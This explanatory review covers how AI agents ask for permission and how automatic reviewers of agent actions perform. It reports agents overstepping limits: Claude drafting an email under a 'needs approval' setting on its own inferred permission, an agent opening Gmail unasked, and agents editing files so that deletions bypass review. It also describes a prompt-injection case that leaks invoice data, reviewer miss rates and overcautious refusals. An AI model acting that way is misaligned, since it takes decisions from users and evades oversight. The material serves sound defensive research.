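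Browser makers have tried to reduce interruptions from permission prompts. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Uppal, Paicu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Chrome used a less conspicuous prompt, which reduced unwanted interruptions and barely changed how often people granted access. The paper adds a machine-learning model that decides when Chrome should use the quieter prompt. A quieter prompt suits a website that can work without sending notifications, but an agent that needs an answer before its next step would have to wait, possibly without the user noticing.

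### Showing what an approval would complete

Some requests look harmless however carefully a person reads them, because the harm comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

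The researchers built a prompt that repeats the user's restriction word for word, names the file and recipient, and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction. A separate program supplies the information by recording what the agent does and tracing where each file's content came from, much as the labels in information-flow control do.

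Eighty volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
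| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

When people saw only a short description, they approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Rearranging those facts into the consequence view may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment for other differences, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

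The consequence view didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence view. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain and that a diagram might work better.

Participants also took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the consequence view than with the short description, and they rated it as considerably more demanding. Over a hundred prompts, the extra time adds up to nearly half an hour. Few people would put up with that for every click an agent makes, so prompts this detailed are practical only if the software saves them for the few actions that could do serious harm.

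The prompts in the study gave participants reliable facts, but a real product would have to find those facts automatically. In a separate test, the tracing program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the user may get a clear, detailed prompt that omits the important fact, which could be more reassuring than a vague prompt. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a better display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. They haven't yet tested whether users would catch a false consequence statement.

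The volunteers also expected to judge requests, and unsafe ones came up constantly. In ordinary use, unsafe requests would be rare, and people would have time to get used to harmless prompts. The consequence view might still do better than a short description then, but the 24.2% figure is probably too optimistic.

### Prompts about open tabs

No published study appears to have tested how people understand a prompt that asks to read their open tabs. The nearest evidence is research on users' beliefs about web agents in general. In *PrivWeb* (2025), participants were unsure what the agents do with their data and had not read the privacy policies. Some thought an agent might collect information without permission or take more than it needed. People with these general worries may still not know which tabs a particular prompt covers.

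*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide what data an agent may use. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns and attached a warning to every permission question, so the answers better reflect what people want when they stop to think than how they respond in the middle of a task. Nobody has yet compared these two kinds of response for tab access.

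The Chrome results also leave open whether people understand an assistant's permission prompts. Respondents were surer of the reason for a request when a website asked for the camera or microphone than when it asked for their location. The reason for an assistant's request is often just as clear, for example when the user has asked it to compare two hotels in open tabs. But knowing the reason doesn't tell the user how much of those tabs the assistant will read.

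Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, a guide for browser feature designers, quotes a standard from the security researcher Ka-Ping Yee. A system is secure from a user's point of view if each party can do only what the user believes it can do. A prompt that names only the tab fails that standard if the user doesn't know that the assistant also reads off-screen text and, in some products, embedded frames.

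It would not be hard to test directly whether people understand these prompts. Researchers could open twelve tabs, show people a vendor's real prompt, and ask them to mark everything the assistant could read if they clicked "Allow".

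## Do standing rules or automatic decisions protect users better than repeated prompts?

If people approve too much when an assistant keeps asking, a product can let them set standing rules in advance, such as "never read my bank account". It can also decide for them, either by predicting their answers or by having an automatic reviewer judge each action. So far, neither approach has clearly protected users better than repeated prompts. In an experiment with ordinary users, people who wrote standing rules allowed more overreach than people who answered every prompt. Automatic reviewers catch far more plainly dangerous commands than tired programmers do, but they approve most actions that go beyond a vaguely worded request.

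### From a user's wish to an enforced limit

When a user says "stay out of my private mail," software still has to work out which actions that rules out and then block them. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* compares how 21 research proposals from 2024 to 2026 handle these steps.

Five of the proposals infer rules from the request and its context instead of asking the user for them. Six accept rules in plain language, and five offer fixed choices like those on a phone ("always", "once", "never"). The rest use security labels or more technical rules, and one lets users write their own code.

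Permissions are easiest for users to state in plain language, but a model then has to translate them. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user can ask to let the agent see the July calendar, and the system drafts a formal permission for the user to check and correct. Withdrawing access is harder because deleting one permission may change nothing if another covers the same data, and the user has to keep track of these overlaps.

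Of the 21 proposals, twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement, and eleven define the rules formally. Twelve proposals try to spare the user effort. Of these, five avoid model-based enforcement and two define their rules formally, but none does both, probably because the rules people find easiest to write are the hardest for a program to apply exactly. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a rule later. Two others learn from the user's choices but don't let the user undo what was learned.

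Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set up new accounts, granted access to a test mailbox or a folder, repeated the same tasks under each setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

| Agent | What the user could set | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, needs approval or blocked, for each kind of action | Claude sometimes created an email draft by itself under "needs approval" |
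| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, on request | Old sessions kept the access, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action | The user could not approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | The agent opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approval of each action, or automatic review | Automatic review was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |

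The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the email draft as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The model had therefore made a decision that the setting was supposed to leave to the user, who could prevent this only by blocking the action altogether. ChatGPT, by contrast, was too cautious and refused to send an email that the researchers had worded to resemble a prompt injection.

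The current version of Michael and Roesner's paper, which draws on sources they consulted in October 2026, reports both the Cowork folder problem and the missing settings in agent mode. Since the tests, Cowork has moved to Anthropic's servers and ChatGPT has gained site permissions in its Work mode, but these changes don't fix either problem.

Claude's default has changed more. In the tests, Claude normally asked the user, but on 22 October Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with automatic review from the following week.

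### Three designs tested on the same day's work

Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), compared three permission designs. Each of the 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

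One group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, an automatic reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, could approve an action or pass it to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions.

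| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved reading private messages, when asked | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Approved reading bank transactions, when asked | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |

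After adjustment for other differences, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), mainly because most rules left the decision to the user. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which prompts the user at the moment of the action, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

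Answering "never" to the rule for private information would have blocked both actions it covered, which were overreach, without getting in the way of any task. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Keeping the choice open was reasonable, since they couldn't know what the assistant would try later. Several had been sure earlier, however, when participants answered questions about similar cases before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant's own rule later led to a prompt about an action that matched one they had answered with "never". They approved the action in 24 of them.

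The approval rates in the last two rows of the table aren't directly comparable across groups. People who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt, so the standing-rules column leaves out the most cautious participants. But the difference remains when they are counted. Including the two people whose "allow" rule let it proceed, the assistant read private messages for 19 of all 35 participants in that group (54%) and bank transactions for 17 (49%), compared with 35% for both when people approved every action. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions. Participants in all three groups reported high control.

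Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a user may still be glad of such an action. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, including all 31 participants in the standing-rules group who were asked. A user has less obvious reason to welcome an assistant reading private messages that the task doesn't need, but participants had little reason to mind because the messages were simulated.

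The automatic reviewer did better than its column suggests. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions: booking the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the bin and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

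These results come from one short simulation by a single author, in which participants spent about 11 minutes and had no money or data of their own at stake. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. The initial sample gave a similar result, with a gap of 25.0 points between standing rules and approval of every action, but it included only 16 people with standing rules. The 14.5-point difference between standing rules and automatic review wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The designs also differed in several respects at once. The four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask", because a single rule about deletion can't allow the assistant to delete duplicates but not old records.

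When participants did choose a firm rule, it worked. "Never" stopped 31 overreach actions without another prompt, although it blocked 11 necessary ones as well. Over a longer period, writing four rules once would also take less time than answering prompts every day.

The simulation's categories were fixed in advance, but a real product would have to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan tested this separately by having a model sort 120 tools by their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The model had mislabelled most of the missed tools with high confidence.

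### The rules programmers write for themselves

Experienced users of coding agents have the opposite habit. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands, which operate the computer directly. It puts rules that allow any command outright at 5%, and rules that amount to the same in practice at another 43%. For instance, a rule that allows every Python program also allows anything such a program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

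Yan's participants wrote rules that left the decision for later, while many of these programmers wrote rules that let the assistant act without asking. This may be because programmers face many more prompts than most participants in the simulation, who had only about ten to answer. While Anthropic's automatic mode is running, it suspends the broadest "allow" rules but keeps the narrower ones and any rules that forbid an action.

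Yan suggests letting the product propose narrower rules. After the user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The user wouldn't have to imagine future cases, but this approach uses past answers as a guide to what the user wants.

### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues took that idea further in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) by building a system that predicts whether a user would share a given piece of data. They asked 205 people in the United States to each train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios from areas such as travel, health and finance, participants said whether the assistant could share each item of data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next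 time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

The system gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions and details such as age, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. A second program looks for people who have made similar decisions and uses their choices to predict the user's, much as online shops recommend products that similar customers bought. If a prediction's confidence score is high enough, the system gives it to the language model as an extra example.

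The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. If the system acted only on those predictions, it would decide about 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of them wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

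The test included only decisions that users had marked "always" or "never", which might be easier to predict than those made in ordinary use. On average, more than half of the answers in the study were neither. The data contained 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no record of a user's decisions, the system was right slightly less often, at 66.9%, but it caught many refusals that such a program would miss. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the user's decisions on one to four earlier requests.

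Accuracy also varied by type of data. The system was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. For employment details and travel history, it allowed 28.6% of the requests that users would have refused. It was therefore most accurate on data that most people would share anyway, and least accurate on some of the data that users most need help with.

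The main objection is that past approvals may not show what someone wants, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Wu and colleagues' participants answered with privacy in mind, but a system in daily use would learn from clicks people make while doing other work. Measured accuracy can be highest when users pay the least attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of their prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their decisions with 97% accuracy without protecting anyone.

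A system that learns from users' answers can learn their mistakes, even when they answer carefully. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants accepted the claim, they shared the data 78.2% of the time. Predicting what a user will approve also differs from judging what the task needs, so an assistant that correctly predicts the user will approve unnecessary access still violates least privilege if it grants that access.

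Prediction seems useful for routine data about which a person has firm, stable views. It would rest on better evidence if the product learned from deliberate decisions, such as those made in a short setup session like the one in the study, and gave less weight to answers given after dozens of prompts in one afternoon. Wu and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept, and they propose referring uncertain cases to the user and letting people revoke or correct its decisions.

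### How an automatic reviewer works

An automatic reviewer judges the action itself rather than predicting what the user would click. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced such a reviewer as a safer alternative to turning all checks off, which some programmers did so they could leave long tasks running. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default, beginning with version 2.1.283.

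When Claude proposes an action that needs review, a separate model reads the user's messages and the actions so far. If the action looks safe, the model allows it quickly. Otherwise, it reasons about the action before deciding. It doesn't read the web pages or files that Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. If the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to manual approval.

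A reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad actions it approves, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for real use.

At these rates, the share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how common bad actions are. If 10 of 10,000 actions go beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer would stop about eight and miss two. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 acceptable actions, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That is still far less trouble than 10,000 prompts, and users would be much more likely to give the few remaining questions their attention.

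Anthropic also gave the reviewer the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers had refused 13.6% of them, and the reviewer blocked 89%. In 800 cases the reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had refused. The testers' performance declined over a long session, but the reviewer's didn't. The study has weaknesses as a measure of human attention, but this is strong evidence that a model can be better than people at spotting an obviously dangerous command among routine ones.

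The comparison from real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose the modes themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval. That could produce such a gap even if both modes were equally safe.

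In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the models failed only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so this result also provides limited evidence of the reviewer's effect. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the reviewer appears to have made a large difference for the model that needed it more.

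### What a reviewer can't know

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that have a clear goal but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 tasks in maintaining software systems, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, each with an answer key that states what the agent may change. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the key allowed.

Part of the problem was that many of the actions never reached the reviewer. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without review. When agents couldn't find the usual command for deleting a record, they often edited the file that held it, which had the same effect. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

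Ji and colleagues stress that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, whereas most real requests may be clearer. Neither figure gives the risk for a particular user.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results for Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks. The LLM reviewers that checked permissions approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, and were about as likely to block a permitted action as a forbidden one.

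In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to a colleague, and the reviewer approves. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. It seems harsh to blame a reviewer for missing an unstated rule, but the colleague would still lose the files.

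Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more bad actions with them. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict when asked to reason about an action. The product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

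The reviewers judged the same actions better after the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

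The effect is much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. That uncertainty is considerable for Claude Code, whose reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts.

Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so their results show what a reviewer can do once somebody has thought of the right limit. Users often won't think of it. Someone who asks for a hotel comparison is unlikely to add "and don't open my health portal", because it hasn't occurred to them that the assistant might. A standing rule can supply a limit the user would forget to repeat, and a reviewer can apply it to actions that nobody listed. The reviewer would still miss some of these actions, however clear the rule, so limits that must always hold need technical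 enforcement, such as the labels that track where content goes.

A more important gap for open tabs and files is that these tests measured what agents change or send, not what they read. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files without review, so a good score on AmPermBench wouldn't show that an assistant had read only the documents it needed.

### Which decisions suit which design

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six permission designs within one system, each giving the user a different role, across three scenarios. Input from the user could strengthen privacy and security considerably, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design did best in every scenario. The users were three kinds of simulated responder, so the results show how the designs perform if people act in certain ways, including if they tire of prompts, but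 not how often real people act in those ways.

Some decisions need the user however good the software becomes. Brigham and colleagues describe an agent managing an inbox that is asked to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger. An automated reviewer can't tell which from the message, and a standing rule about "family" doesn't help if the agent doesn't know who the user's relatives are. The user can often answer at once, provided the prompt names the sender and the user hasn't already faced dozens of prompts that day.

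In the hotel example, the assistant doesn't need the bank or the health portal to compare two hotels or to plan most other trips. The user can set a "never" rule for both once, and it will still apply when they are tired. An automatic reviewer suits the dozens of clicks through room types and dates, because nobody would read that many prompts carefully. The mailbox is harder because it holds both the airline's message and the clinic's letters. "Ask" is the sensible choice there, and most of Yan's participants thought it was for nearly everything. But it protects the letters only if the user refuses a request to read the whole inbox and shares just the airline's message.
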